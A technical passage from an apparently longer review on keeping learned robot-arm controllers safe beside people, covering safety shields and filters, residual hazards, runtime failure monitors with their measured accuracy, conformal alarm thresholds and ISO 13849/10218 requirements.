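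Each participant assembled a jigsaw puzzle at a table outside the robot's workspace. The pieces lay at the base of the moving robot, and the participant had to fetch them one at a time. They did this 12 times, four on each of three days. The fixed zone extended 37 cm beyond the robot's workspace, the distance a person moving at 2 m/s covers during the 0.186 seconds of sensing delay and braking.

| Median per trial | Shield | Fixed zone |
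| --- | --- | --- |
| Time the robot lost | 36.2 s | 56.6 s |
| Time the person took | 137.4 s | 128.5 s |

The robot's 36% saving was highly statistically significant and barely changed from the first day to the last. The difference in the people's times was not significant, so the shield made the robot more productive without a clear effect on the person.

The shield's effect on how safe people felt was less favourable. After one trial, the two groups felt about equally safe. After 12, both felt safer, but the fixed-zone group felt safer than the shield group. Six of the 15 in the shield group said they needed more time to adapt to the robot, compared with one of the 13 in the other group. Pereira and colleagues suggest that people may prefer the fixed zone because the robot stops earlier and further away. The difference in how safe the groups felt after 12 trials had a p-value of 0.01,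 which is only moderately strong evidence in a study that tested about a dozen hypotheses on 28 people.

The robot was also easy to work beside because it followed programmed straight lines at up to 0.43 m/s, couldn't trap anybody, and tracked markers that the participants wore. The trials therefore can't show how people would react to a faster arm moved by a learned controller. Even with this simple robot, one participant wrongly believed that it sped up after a stop to make up for lost time, and another wrongly believed that it was gradually adapting to them.

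## What does overriding a learned controller do to its behaviour?

The robot in Pereira and colleagues' trials followed programmed lines, so after each stop it continued along the same line. A learned controller has to choose its next action from wherever the filter has left the arm, and it may choose badly if the demonstrations never included that position.

Suppose the sorting arm's demonstrators always brought the gripper to a block through a corridor about 10 cm wide. The arm also has a barrier-function filter, which replaces each command with the nearest permitted one. When a hand appears in the corridor, the filter moves the gripper 20 cm to the side. This keeps the hand safe, but the wrist camera now shows the table from a position that is in none of the recorded demonstrations. The network still outputs an action. If that action moves the gripper back towards the hand, the filter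 pushes it away again. If it moves the gripper further away, the arm may never get back to the block. This is compounding error in which the filter causes the first deviation, and it happens when somebody is close to the arm.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an intervention-induced shift. Because of it, a success rate measured without the filter is weak evidence of how often the same network will succeed with the filter on.

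### Braking without leaving the path

Römer and colleagues avoid most of the shift by letting the filter change the arm's timing but not its route. Their filter, called PACS (November 2025), adapts the reachability shield to controllers that output action chunks:

1. The network outputs a chunk of changes in joint angle. Adding these up from the arm's current position gives a series of waypoints.
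2. A planner computes the fastest motion through all the waypoints that respects the joints' limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes).
3. The shield checks this motion up to a thousand times a second and, if a check fails, brakes the arm along the same path.
4. After about 0.2 seconds, the network outputs a new chunk, starting from wherever on the path the arm has got to.

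The second step matters because earlier shields of this type accepted only one target, where the arm had to stop. In simulation, a version of PACS that planned one action at a time succeeded in 41–44% of rollouts, compared with 69–72% for the full version.

A braking arm stays in familiar positions but moves at an unfamiliar speed. On the real robot, Römer and colleagues therefore gave the network only camera images and joint angles, not velocity, so its inputs are much the same whether the arm moves slowly or quickly. This also keeps the network from learning to maintain the current speed, which would prevent it from restarting after a stop. In simulation, the network received positions from the last two time steps, which indirectly reveal the speed, but braking did not visibly harm its behaviour either.

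The person's timing relative to the arm can still differ from the demonstrations. If the arm arrives two seconds late, the person's hand may be somewhere it never was when the demonstrator's gripper reached that point.

### How well PACS worked

Römer and colleagues first simulated three standard tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. They added a ball that moved across the table in fixed patterns and ran 100 rollouts of each task.

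| How the arm was controlled | Cube | Can | Nut | Average success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original motion controller, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| PACS planner, shield off | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Barrier-function filter | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, no contact with a moving arm | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

Switching on the shield made almost no difference, while the barrier-function filter made the robot nearly useless. But success had already fallen from 91% to 70% before the shield was switched on. Römer and colleagues attribute this drop mostly to small errors in converting gripper positions into joint angles. PACS needed that conversion in these tasks, but not on the real arm, where the network output joint angles directly.

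The real tasks were similar to the sorting table task. In one, the robot put red blocks into a box while a person took the green ones. In another, it took a block from a person's moving hand, and in a third, it put a forkful of food into a mouth. The researchers trained each controller on 50 demonstrations and ran 30 rollouts with the filter off and 30 with it on.

| Task | Success, filter off | Success, PACS | Time steps that broke the constraint, filter off |
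| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Taking a block from a hand | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| The same, with a small VLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding | 63% | 63% | 85% |

The unfiltered controllers broke the safety constraint in 56% of time steps on average, and at least once in every rollout they completed. With PACS, there were no violations.

For sorting, the researchers also tried a barrier-function filter, and success fell to 13 of 30 rollouts (43%), compared with 24 for PACS. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. The gripper's recorded paths help explain it, as the barrier function often pushed the gripper outside the region the demonstrations covered, and the controller struggled to bring it back.

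In the sorting task, a time step counts as a violation if the person could have touched the arm before it stopped, even if she didn't, so the 56% is not a collision rate. That condition is often met at a shared table, and a demonstrator steering the arm by hand would probably break the same rule. The figure is still good evidence that imitation alone doesn't produce a controller that obeys the rule.

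PACS had no violations in 120 rollouts, but by the zero-failure bound, the true violation rate could still be as high as 2.5%. The filter enforces the same condition that the researchers counted, so this result mainly shows that the software worked. Confidence in a lower rate has to come from the shield's proof, which depends on assumptions about how fast people move and how accurately the sensors locate them. The success totals, 95 without the filter and 96 with it, can't rule out that the filter lowers the success rate by up to about nine percentage points.

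The feeding figures come from rollouts on a printed face with a hole for the mouth. A real person took part only in a demonstration without reported rates. A printed face doesn't cough or lean forward, so the rollouts are better evidence of precision than of safety with a real person. The energy limit for this task was 0.001 J, because the fork might hit an eye. For an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg, that limit corresponds to a speed of about 2.6 cm/s.

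### Teaching the robot ways around

PACS can't get past an obstacle that stays in its way. Huang and colleagues therefore let a barrier-function filter push the gripper aside, and train the network to continue the task from there. Recording the filter's interventions as training data would be awkward, because they depend on the network, which hasn't been trained yet. Instead, the network learns from people demonstrating the task along different routes.

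Let $p_0$ describe how often each situation occurs in ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the same for the new ones, and $p_S$ the same for the robot with its filter on. If a share $\beta$ of the data is new, the distance $D$ between the combined data and the filtered robot's situations satisfies

$$D(p_{\text{mix}}, p_S) \le (1-\beta)\,D(p_0, p_S) + \beta\,D(p_\nu, p_S)$$

Here $D$ runs from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). Suppose that 150 of 200 demonstrations are new, and that the distances on the right are 1.6 for the old demonstrations and 0.8 for the new ones. The combined data are then at a distance of at most 1.0, instead of 1.6. This only helps if the new demonstrations are closer to what the filtered robot encounters, which has to be tested in the experiments because nobody can check it in advance.

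A real robot arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an object blocking the direct route. Each network was trained on 200 demonstrations of the task. The table shows how often each network finished the task without a collision in 20 rollouts with the filter on.

| Training data | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
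| Direct routes only | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Plus varied routes, nothing in the way | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Plus detours around an obstacle | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The first row shows that the harm a filter does depends on the network. With the same filter and data, GR00T did far better than π0.5, so the 4% that Römer and colleagues measured for a barrier function doesn't apply to every controller.

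The second row is the most useful for human safety because nobody had to predict where an obstacle would be. Varied routes may also help with other tasks. When Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 sponge detours and 100 direct drawer demonstrations, it closed the drawer safely in 65% of rollouts.

The varied data make success more likely, but only the filter can guarantee safety. When the researchers switched it off, 20–35% of π0.5's sponge rollouts ended in a collision in familiar layouts and 50–65% in unfamiliar ones. But the guarantee depends on a camera system finding the obstacle, and the filter models only the gripper, so it wouldn't stop the elbow from hitting somebody. The obstacles were also objects placed on the table, whereas a person's hand can follow the gripper into its detour.

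### Learning with the shield switched on

A robot that learns by trial and error can adapt to the filter during training. In Thumm and Althoff's simulations, the filter was active from the first attempt, so the network learned from situations in which the filter had just stopped the arm. When a person stood in the direct path, the network trained with the filter learned to go around them, while the one trained without it never learned to reach the goal. The filter also gave the network more time to learn, because a collision ended the attempt.

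Frequent emergency stops are still a nuisance because they are abrupt and the arm takes time to restart. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) describes a way to reduce them by checking each action for its whole duration before the arm starts it. If the action might trigger a stop, one version of the method tries random alternatives until one passes, and the other moves the target to a nearby safe point. In a simulated reaching task beside a person, both versions cut the share of decisions with an emergency stop from 2.5% to about 0.25%, with little or no loss of performance.

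One alternative is to penalise the robot for every stop. On a simpler task with a simulated wheeled robot, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot learned to put avoiding stops above everything else, and its performance dropped sharply.

In both studies, the shield's guarantee holds under its usual assumptions because the shield still checks every movement. Replacing actions early only reduces how often the shield has to intervene. Random replacements suit a robot that trains with them, but for a controller that imitates demonstrations, they could cause the shift that PACS avoids.

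### Choosing actions that leave a safe way to finish

An action can be safe in itself and still leave the robot with no safe next move. The sorting arm might reach over the person's forearm for a block without touching her, and then be unable to pull back safely when she raises her arm.

Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, derive a rule for avoiding this without retraining. In its simplest form, it scores an action $a$ as

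$$\text{score}(a) = \pi(a) \times P(\text{safe completion} \mid a)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the action, and the second factor assumes that the same network continues afterwards. If reaching over the forearm has a probability of 0.6 but leads to safe completion only 10% of the time, it scores 0.06. A detour with a probability of 0.3 and a 50% chance of safe completion scores 0.15 and wins.

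Computing the second factor exactly would take too long, so the practical method uses rough clues such as recent collisions and failed moves. It intervenes mainly when the network is about to repeat a move that has just failed or caused a collision, and it compares up to about a dozen alternatives. In six settings with a simulated household robot, it reduced the average safety cost, a running count of unsafe events, by 1.9% to 57.5%. Success rates stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original. A comparison method that judged only the next move had a much lower safety cost, but part of that reduction came from attempts that ended early, and its success rate fell by up to 20 percentage points.

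This approach makes unsafe events less likely but does not rule them out. It also relies on safety costs reported by the simulator, which a real robot would have to detect for itself. Simulating the future helped only a little. In one setting, it raised the number of attempts completed without an unsafe event from 48 to 52 out of 172.

### Penalising danger during training

A developer can also try to make the network itself safer, so that a filter has less to correct. SafeVLA (2025) fine-tunes a VLA by trial and error with a penalty for unsafe events. The training looks for a controller that maximises

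$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d)$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task, $C$ is the safety cost of an attempt and $d$ is the permitted average. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above $d$ and falls when it is below.

A limit on the average number of dangerous contacts still allows some to happen. If the sorting arm's budget were 0.01 dangerous contacts per rollout, it could strike somebody every 83 minutes and stay within it. In *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) prove that a related method keeps the measured average cost close to its budget under certain conditions, but they state that this doesn't make every attempt, or even every version of the controller, safe.

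*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) replaces the single penalty with a switch between two training objectives. A second network estimates whether the robot can still avoid danger from its current state. If the robot can, training rewards only progress on the task. Otherwise, training rewards only getting back to safety. A vision-language model supplies the safety labels by rating images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is.

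In a simulated task where an arm had to reach past a cylinder, the average safety cost was 45.0 with ordinary training, 13.4 with SafeVLA and 3.5 with ShieldVLA. The share of attempts that reached the goal without a violation was 10%, 34% and 45%, respectively. On a task of fetching household objects, the costs were 14.1, 9.0 and 5.5. But Nguyen and colleagues measured a cost of 3.5 for a SafeVLA model on the same kind of task. Their test episodes and training runs may differ, but their result makes ShieldVLA's lead over SafeVLA less certain than it appears from one paper's table.

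ShieldVLA has no shield at run time, despite its name. Both methods only make harm less likely, and they leave far too much unsafe behaviour for a robot to work beside a person without a filter.

### When the arm can only wait

If the person rests her forearm across the route to the last red block, a path-consistent filter stops the arm for as long as she stays there. The camera image and joint angles hardly change, so the network will probably keep proposing similar actions. Some controllers sample their actions at random and may eventually try another block, but PACS does not ensure this.

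Thumm and Althoff's simulations give some idea of how often this could happen. When the goals were random, about 25% of the shielded robot's attempts timed out after at most 20 seconds. A manual check found that the person was blocking the way in most unsuccessful cases. Another 10% of attempts ended when the person walked into the stationary arm. Real people may move out of the way, which the recorded person couldn't do, but they may also wait for the robot to move first.

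A developer could set a time limit, after which the arm signals to the person, tries another block or retraces its path. Retracing its path keeps the arm in familiar positions, and the shield can check this movement like any other. For lasting obstacles, the developer could add demonstrations of detours, as Huang and colleagues did, and have a shield check the whole arm's movement along the detour. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Römer and colleagues tested that combination.

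Where a robot stops isn't always a good place for it to wait, either. If the feeding robot's fork stops inside somebody's mouth, it has no kinetic energy and satisfies the safety constraint, but the person still needs it to come out.

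## What harm can still happen inside the limits?

People can come to harm inside the limits because the filter has wrong information about where they are, or because the danger doesn't depend on anything the filter checks.

### When the assumptions about the person fail

In the proof behind PACS, the filter that brakes an arm along its planned path, Römer and colleagues assume that sensors measure people's positions and speeds with a bounded error and a limited delay, that people's speed and acceleration have upper limits, and that the arm follows its planned motion closely. The proof also applies only if the system has detected the person.

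If a person moves faster than the filter assumes, the resulting contact may be only moderately bad. Suppose the person at the sorting table grabs for a block at 2.5 m/s, although the filter assumes at most 1.6 m/s. The arm is moving at 1 m/s and her hand starts 119 cm away, exactly the separation the formula requires. By the time she reaches the arm, it has slowed to 8 cm/s. If sensing errors had already used up the 30 cm of allowances, it would still be moving at 44 cm/s, which is above the 30 cm/s limit for a trapped hand.

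The assumption about delay is the easiest to check during operation. Every measurement can carry a time stamp, and the filter can stop the arm if the newest one is too old. Without this check, if a camera froze for a quarter of a second, the arm and a person could come 65 cm closer together undetected.

The bound on position error is harder to defend, because real sensors seldom have a hard limit on their errors. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the filter allows for 10 cm. A larger error in the dangerous direction occurs about once in 3.5 million measurements, or once in just under ten hours for a sensor that takes 100 measurements a second. Most such errors would be harmless, because the person is rarely right at the permitted distance at that moment. But the bell curve doesn't account for mistakes such as taking a reflection for the person's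 hand, which can make a tracking system wrong by half a metre in every image.

### A hand behind the bin

Failing to detect the person at all is much worse. Suppose her hand is behind the bin, where the camera can't see it. The gripper is moving at 1 m/s when the hand comes out 40 cm away, moving towards the gripper at 1.6 m/s.

The gap shrinks by 26 cm during the 0.1 seconds before the arm reacts. The arm then brakes for 0.06 seconds before it meets her hand, but is still moving at 0.81 m/s. They are closing at 2.41 m/s, and in the two-body collision model the force on her hand is about 470 N, well above the 280 N limit. This happens even though she moved no faster than the filter assumed, the sensors reacted on time and the arm braked as designed.

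If the filter treated every space the camera can't see as if it contained a hand, the arm could never put a block in the bin, because it must be stationary whenever a hand is within 46 cm. A transparent bin or a second camera above the table would remove most of the hidden space. If the developer allows gentle contact, the arm could also approach the bin at up to 0.30 m/s, the limit for a blunt gripper and a trapped hand.

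Even with a clear view, software has to find the hand in the image. That software is often another neural network, which again raises the question of whether it had enough training data. AMLAS suits a detector better than a controller, but the required reliability is very high. If every missed reach leads to a dangerous contact, the detector can miss only one reach in 6 million to meet the yardstick of one dangerous failure in a million hours.

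Error rates per image can make a detector look better than it is. If a glove causes the detector to miss a hand in one image, it will probably do the same in the next thirty. If misses were independent, a detector that misses a hand in 1% of images would miss it in three images in a row only once in a million. Developers should therefore count missed reaches instead of missed images, and report them separately for gloves, tools and poor light.

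Pereira et al. and Thumm et al. tracked people with motion capture, so their trials don't show how often an ordinary camera system would miss somebody.

### Hot coffee, knives and falling blocks

Some hazards, which robotics researchers call semantic hazards, depend on what an object is and what is happening to it, not just on how the robot moves. A student project at Carnegie Mellon University gives the example that pouring water into a cup is fine but pouring it near a power outlet isn't. The setting matters too. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) point out in *To Do or Not to Do* that a spill is a serious threat in an older person's home but may be less of one in a factory.

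A filter can even cause such an accident. Suppose the sorting arm is carrying a cup of hot coffee towards the person at 1 m/s, and the filter brakes at 3.3 m/s² to protect her from a collision. The surface of the coffee then tilts by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan\theta = \frac{a}{g} = \frac{3.3}{9.8} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta \approx 19^\circ$$

When the robot arm brakes, coffee in a cup 8 cm wide rises about 1.4 cm up the side nearest the person, even without sloshing. If the cup is filled to within 1 cm of the rim, coffee spills toward the person. Braking half as hard would halve the rise but increase the separation the arm needs from 119 cm to 182 cm. If the safety filter stops the arm while it is pouring from a kettle, the kettle stays tilted and keeps pouring.

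The limits also don't cover dropped objects, because the filter checks the energy of the arm but not that of its load after release. Even if the arm is motionless, a 200 g block that slips from the gripper 25 cm above a person's hand lands with 0.49 J, which is Thumm and colleagues' limit for a blunt blow to the hand. A 2 kg load dropped from the same height has ten times as much energy.

The filter can apply the limits for sharp tools only if it has the right information about what the gripper is holding. If the arm picks up a knife while the filter still uses the limits for a blunt object, the arm may hit a trapped hand with about 25 times the energy permitted for a sharp tool. A robot can also cause harm without any dangerous motion, for example by handing somebody bleach instead of water. Learned controllers do fetch wrong objects, such as the can of soup in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

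Once somebody has identified a semantic hazard, it can often be written as an ordinary motion limit that a filter can enforce, such as "never hold an open cup above a hand" or "tilt a full cup by no more than 5 degrees". Recognising when these limits apply is harder. An ordinary camera can't measure whether coffee is hot, so a simple rule that treats every open cup as hot is probably safer than relying on a network's estimate. The SafeStage results suggest that just telling the controller about the danger isn't enough.

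### Learning the limits from demonstrations

If nobody can write down all the limits, perhaps a robot can learn them from the same demonstrations as the task. Ahmed and colleagues propose generating many camera positions near those in the demonstrations and using an image-synthesis model to render the view from each. Each position gets a score, which is positive only if the goal object is visible and the controller's image-processing network produces features similar to those from the demonstrations. The positions with non-negative scores form the "safe" set. During operation, a recovery controller changes the network's commands as little as possible to keep the arm inside this set.

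On a real robot arm in an uncluttered scene, the recovery controller raised one network's success rate from 55–62% to 85–87%. In simulation, it raised another's from 40–70% to 98–99%. Without the controller, this second network scored 40% in 60 rollouts and 70% in 100, which is a suspiciously large difference, much bigger than chance would normally produce. So the size of the improvement is uncertain, but both networks improved in every complete comparison.

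"Safe" in this work means that the robot is likely to complete its task. Ahmed and colleagues call this property an "execution guarantee", but about one rollout in seven failed on the real robot. Their proof also assumes that nothing obstructs the view of the goal unless it did so in the demonstrations, so it doesn't cover a person's hand obstructing the view while reaching for the same block.

The method could still be useful alongside a motion filter, because it keeps the arm in positions where the network works well, which barrier-function filters do not do. The motion filter would need to be able to override the recovery controller, which might steer the arm back to a familiar position where somebody's hand now is.

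### Robots that fall over when they stop

A robot arm bolted to a table can reach a safe state by locking its brakes and staying where it is, even without power. A two-legged humanoid robot doesn't have this option, and ISO's draft standard for balancing industrial robots describes them as machines that "could become unstable in the absence of power".

The energy in a fall is far beyond any of the contact limits. Suppose a humanoid weighs 60 kg, is 1.7 m tall and has its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor. If it falls flat, its centre of mass drops by about 0.8 m, which releases

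$$60 \times 9.8 \times 0.8 \approx 470\ \text{J}$$

This energy is nearly a thousand times the limit for a blunt blow to a hand. Only part of it would go into a person underneath, but even a hundredth would exceed that limit.

Stopping from a walk also takes room. In a standard simplified model, the robot is a mass at constant height $h$ on a weightless leg. Gravity accelerates the mass away from the supporting foot at $(g/h)x$, where $x$ is the horizontal distance between them. A robot moving at speed $v$ comes to rest above its foot only if it has placed the foot ahead of its centre of mass by

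$$x = v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

A robot walking at 1 m/s covers 30 cm in 0.3 seconds. If a toddler is sitting within that distance, the robot has to step somewhere else and keep moving.

This undermines the proof behind the safety shield, which relies on every braking motion ending in a state where the robot can remain indefinitely. For a humanoid, the nearest equivalent is standing upright, which is safe only while the battery, sensors, motors and balance controller all work and nobody pushes the robot too hard. If the balance controller is itself a neural network, there is no longer a simple, trusted backup either. Kneeling or sitting down would be more stable, but the robot may not have enough time or space to do so when somebody steps in front of it. A sorting robot would probably gain little from legs, and a wide, heavy base on wheels avoids most of these problems for work close to people.

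### Monitors that detect a coming failure

A filter checks only the limits that somebody wrote down. A runtime monitor's task is broader and vaguer. It is meant to raise an alarm when the controller is in an unfamiliar situation or seems about to fail, so that the robot can stop, try something else or ask for help.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes Sentinel, a monitor that combines two detectors. The first, STAC, compares successive action chunks. The robot switches to a new chunk partway through the old one, so both contain actions for the next few moments. These actions mostly agree in familiar situations, but a failing controller may plan to go left, then right, then left again. Even a good controller may have two reasonable options, so STAC samples many versions of each chunk and adds up the differences between successive sets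 over the rollout.

STAC can't detect a failure in which the robot's actions are wrong but consistent. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to judge from video whether the robot is making progress. In simulated tasks where most failures were of this kind, STAC alone caught 44% of failures and the two together caught 93%. The vision-language model took 14 seconds on average to answer, so it is suitable only for problems that don't need an immediate response.

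On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful rollouts. The alarms came 9.6 seconds into the rollout on average. By the same reasoning as for zero-failure tests, detecting ten out of ten failures is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

Later monitors use other signals. *SAFE* (2025) reports that a VLA's internal activations during failures look similar across different tasks. A small network trained on activations from successful and failed rollouts produces a failure score, and running it takes less than a millisecond. In simulation, a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one about 81% of the time for tasks in the training data and 78% for new tasks, compared with 50% for guessing.

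*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a method for predicting failures that needs no examples of failure. It raises an alarm only when, over the same short period, the camera images are unlike those from successful rollouts and the sampled actions are unusually scattered. Both conditions are required so that a harmless change in the scene does not always trigger an alarm.

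*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, October 2026) describes the newest of these monitors. It uses one network trained to estimate from the current images how likely failure is, and another trained to predict how that estimate will change if the robot carries out its next action chunk. Either network can raise an alarm. The team recorded π0.5 on three real tasks and ran several monitors on the same recordings. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without a false alarm.

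| Monitor | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| STAC | 61% | 72% | 55% |
| FIPER | 51% | 76% | 80% |
| SAFE | 69% | 89% | 68% |
| ReAP | 71% | 90% | 80% |

ReAP is the best or equal best on every task, although it has an advantage over STAC and FIPER because it trains on failed rollouts. Still, 71% is far too low for a safety function. A monitor with that score could, for example, miss 29% of failures and also interrupt 29% of successful rollouts.

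### Where to set the alarm

Each of these monitors produces a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Conformal prediction is a way to choose this threshold so that false alarms stay below a target rate, without assuming a particular shape for the scores' distribution.

Suppose the sorting arm's developer records 50 successful rollouts and notes the highest score in each. She wants false alarms in at most 5% of successful rollouts. Now add one new successful rollout. If it comes from the same conditions as the others, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 51, from lowest to highest (ignoring ties). If she sets the threshold at the $k$th smallest of her 50 scores, a false alarm occurs only if the new score ranks above position $k$, so

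$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{51-k}{51}$$

This is 5.9% with $k = 48$, which is too high, and 3.9% with $k = 49$, so she uses the 49th smallest score. In general, with $n$ rollouts and a target of $\delta$, the right score is the $k$th smallest, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\delta)$ rounded up.

The rule also requires at least 19 rollouts for a 5% target. Agia and colleagues calibrated their monitors for real robots on ten, as did Römer, Kobras and colleagues. With ten rollouts, even setting the threshold at the highest score guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most one in 11.

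The 3.9% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 50 rollouts that the developer might have recorded. There is about a 28% chance that the true rate for her threshold is above 5%. The sorting arm completes 72 rollouts an hour, so even at 3.9% it would raise nearly three false alarms an hour.

This calculation uses no failed rollouts. A monitor that produces random numbers would meet the 5% target and miss about 96% of failures. A monitor with no alarm would also meet the target. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee on detecting failures would require data from failed rollouts.

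FIPER's results show the trade-off involved in keeping false alarms low. They are averaged over three simulated and two real tasks, and over false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%.

| Type of threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Average time of alarm (share of time limit) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varies over time, no guarantee | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Varies over time, guaranteed | 72% | 84% | 47% |
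| Constant, guaranteed | 59% | 87% | 45% |

The best-known figures for FIPER come from the first row, which has no guarantee. In the other two rows, at least 90% of successful rollouts should have passed without an alarm, but only 84% and 87% did. The most likely reason is that the tests included altered objects and positions, while the guarantee covers only rollouts like those used for calibration.

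At the sorting table, false alarms would outnumber real ones by so much that people would soon stop paying attention to the monitor. Suppose one rollout in 100 fails and the monitor performs as in the second row. In 1,000 rollouts, it catches 7 of the 10 failures and raises 158 false alarms, about 11 an hour.

### When the scene changes

The guarantee no longer holds in unfamiliar situations, where a monitor would be most useful. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SAFECAST* on a real robot arm, using new objects, clutter, different lighting and reworded instructions. For π0, SAFE had an F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, of 0.41, while raising an alarm in every rollout would have scored 0.73.

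That comparison is a little harsh on SAFE, because a constant alarm scores well on F1 when more than half of the rollouts fail, as they did here. But it shows that a monitor calibrated in one setting can be nearly useless in another. Rajaprakash and colleagues address this by running the robot in deliberately altered scenes and including those rollouts in the monitor's training and calibration. This raised the score to 0.54 for π0, still below the constant alarm's score, and from 0.75 to 0.81 for a related model, π0-FAST. As with the controllers, varied data help with the kinds of change they include.

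How well a monitor detects failures also depends on the controller. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) trained a monitor to recognise when a failure begins. On new tasks, it ranked a failed rollout above a successful one 82% of the time for π0 but only 50% of the time for OpenVLA, which is no better than guessing. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so there are no overlapping chunks of actions to compare. The three models tested also fail differently. π0 tends to repeat an unsuccessful grasp, π0-FAST swings the arm about, and OpenVLA often freezes.

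Ma and colleagues also tested SAFE, which scored 54% on new tasks with OpenVLA, compared with 73% in the *SAFE* paper. Their version of the monitor had trained on only three of the benchmark's ten tasks, while the original had trained on seven. Evidently, a monitor can also have too little training data.

### What a monitor would miss at the sorting table

Monitors are too slow to prevent most collisions. On a powerful data-centre processor, ReAP takes about 10 milliseconds to assess an image and 81 to produce an action chunk and assess it, while FIPER takes about 225. An arm moving at 1 m/s covers 22 cm in 225 milliseconds, and FIPER also has to accumulate evidence over several decisions. Such delays would be acceptable only if the warning signs came early, so the filter has to provide the fast reaction. A monitor is better suited to slower problems, such as an arm that has lost track of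 its task or is about to hand over the wrong object.

Published warning times can also be misleading. In simulation, ReAP's alarms came about 40% of the way through failed rollouts on average, with missed failures counted as 100%, but this figure doesn't show whether the alarms came before or after the failures began. Ma and colleagues marked the start of each failure by hand, and with their best threshold the average alarm came before the average start. That measurement is more useful, although many alarms could still have come after the failure began.

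A confident mistake, such as closing the gripper on fingers that are where a block usually sits, may produce no alarm. The action chunks agree with each other, so STAC detects nothing. FIPER raises an alarm only when the actions are scattered and the images are unfamiliar, so it would probably miss the mistake too. In tests with the time-varying threshold, a version of FIPER that needs only one of these signs caught every failure but raised a false alarm in 95% of successful rollouts.

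The monitors that learn from failed rollouts also have a weakness in how failure is defined. SAFE and ReAP both count a rollout as a success if the robot completes the task, so a rollout in which the robot completes the task unsafely enters the training data as an example of good behaviour.

Developers can correct this by labelling every rollout with a dangerous contact as a failure. With enough of these rollouts, they could also use the conformal method in reverse to limit missed failures. For example, if they had 50 harmful rollouts, a threshold just below the second-lowest score would miss less than 5% of similar ones, though it might raise far more false alarms. Developers could collect 50 rollouts with dropped blocks in an afternoon, but for crushed fingers they would have to use the padded dummy hand.

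## What evidence do standards and law ask for?

A monitor that misses a quarter of failures may still be useful, but the sorting arm's developer can't rely on it to protect the person opposite. Industrial standards require that protection to come from a safety function, which is a function of the control system with a known, very low rate of dangerous failure.

### Risk assessment, performance levels and validation

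The developer first lists the hazards of the whole application, including the gripper, the blocks and the table. She removes what she can by design and adds safeguards for the rest. If a safeguard, such as a stop when a hand comes too close, depends on the control system, she also has to work out how reliable it must be. ISO 13849-1, a widely used standard for machine control systems, defines five performance levels.

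| Performance level | Highest permitted rate of dangerous failure |
| --- | --- |
| a | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| b | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| c | 1 in about 330,000 hours |
| d | 1 in 1 million hours |
| e | 1 in 10 million hours |

The required level depends on how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. At the sorting table, the arm could crush a finger and the person reaches in all day, so the required level is d if she can usually pull her hand back in time and e if she can't.

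The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, generally required level d and a design in which no single fault disables the safety function. The 2025 edition sets requirements for individual safety functions, and level d remains common.

Nobody runs a stop function for 3 million hours to show that it meets level d. Engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose the arm has two separate stopping channels, each of which fails dangerously once in 200,000 hours on average, and a self-test every eight hours finds any failure. The rate at which both fail within the same eight hours is

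$$2 \times \frac{1}{200{,}000} \times \frac{4}{200{,}000} = 2 \times 10^{-10}\ \text{per hour}$$

or once in 5 billion hours. If 2% of failures affect both channels at once, for instance through a power surge, those alone add one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. The shared failures dominate, but the arm still meets level d.

This works for relays and sensors because they wear out at rates that manufacturers have measured on large numbers of them, but it doesn't work for a neural network that detects hands. Two channels that run the same network can both miss a gloved hand while all the hardware is working properly, and the calculation above still gives level d. For ordinary software, the standards address design faults by requiring a disciplined process of specification, review and testing. That process starts from a specification, which a learned detector lacks.

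The last step is to validate the finished application. At the sorting table, that means measuring the arm's stopping distance, checking that the sensors respond, and measuring contact forces if the design allows contact. The scope statements of ISO 10218 don't mention machine learning, but the safety functions have to meet their requirements whether an engineer programmed the arm's movements or a network learned them.

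### Keeping the network out of the safety function

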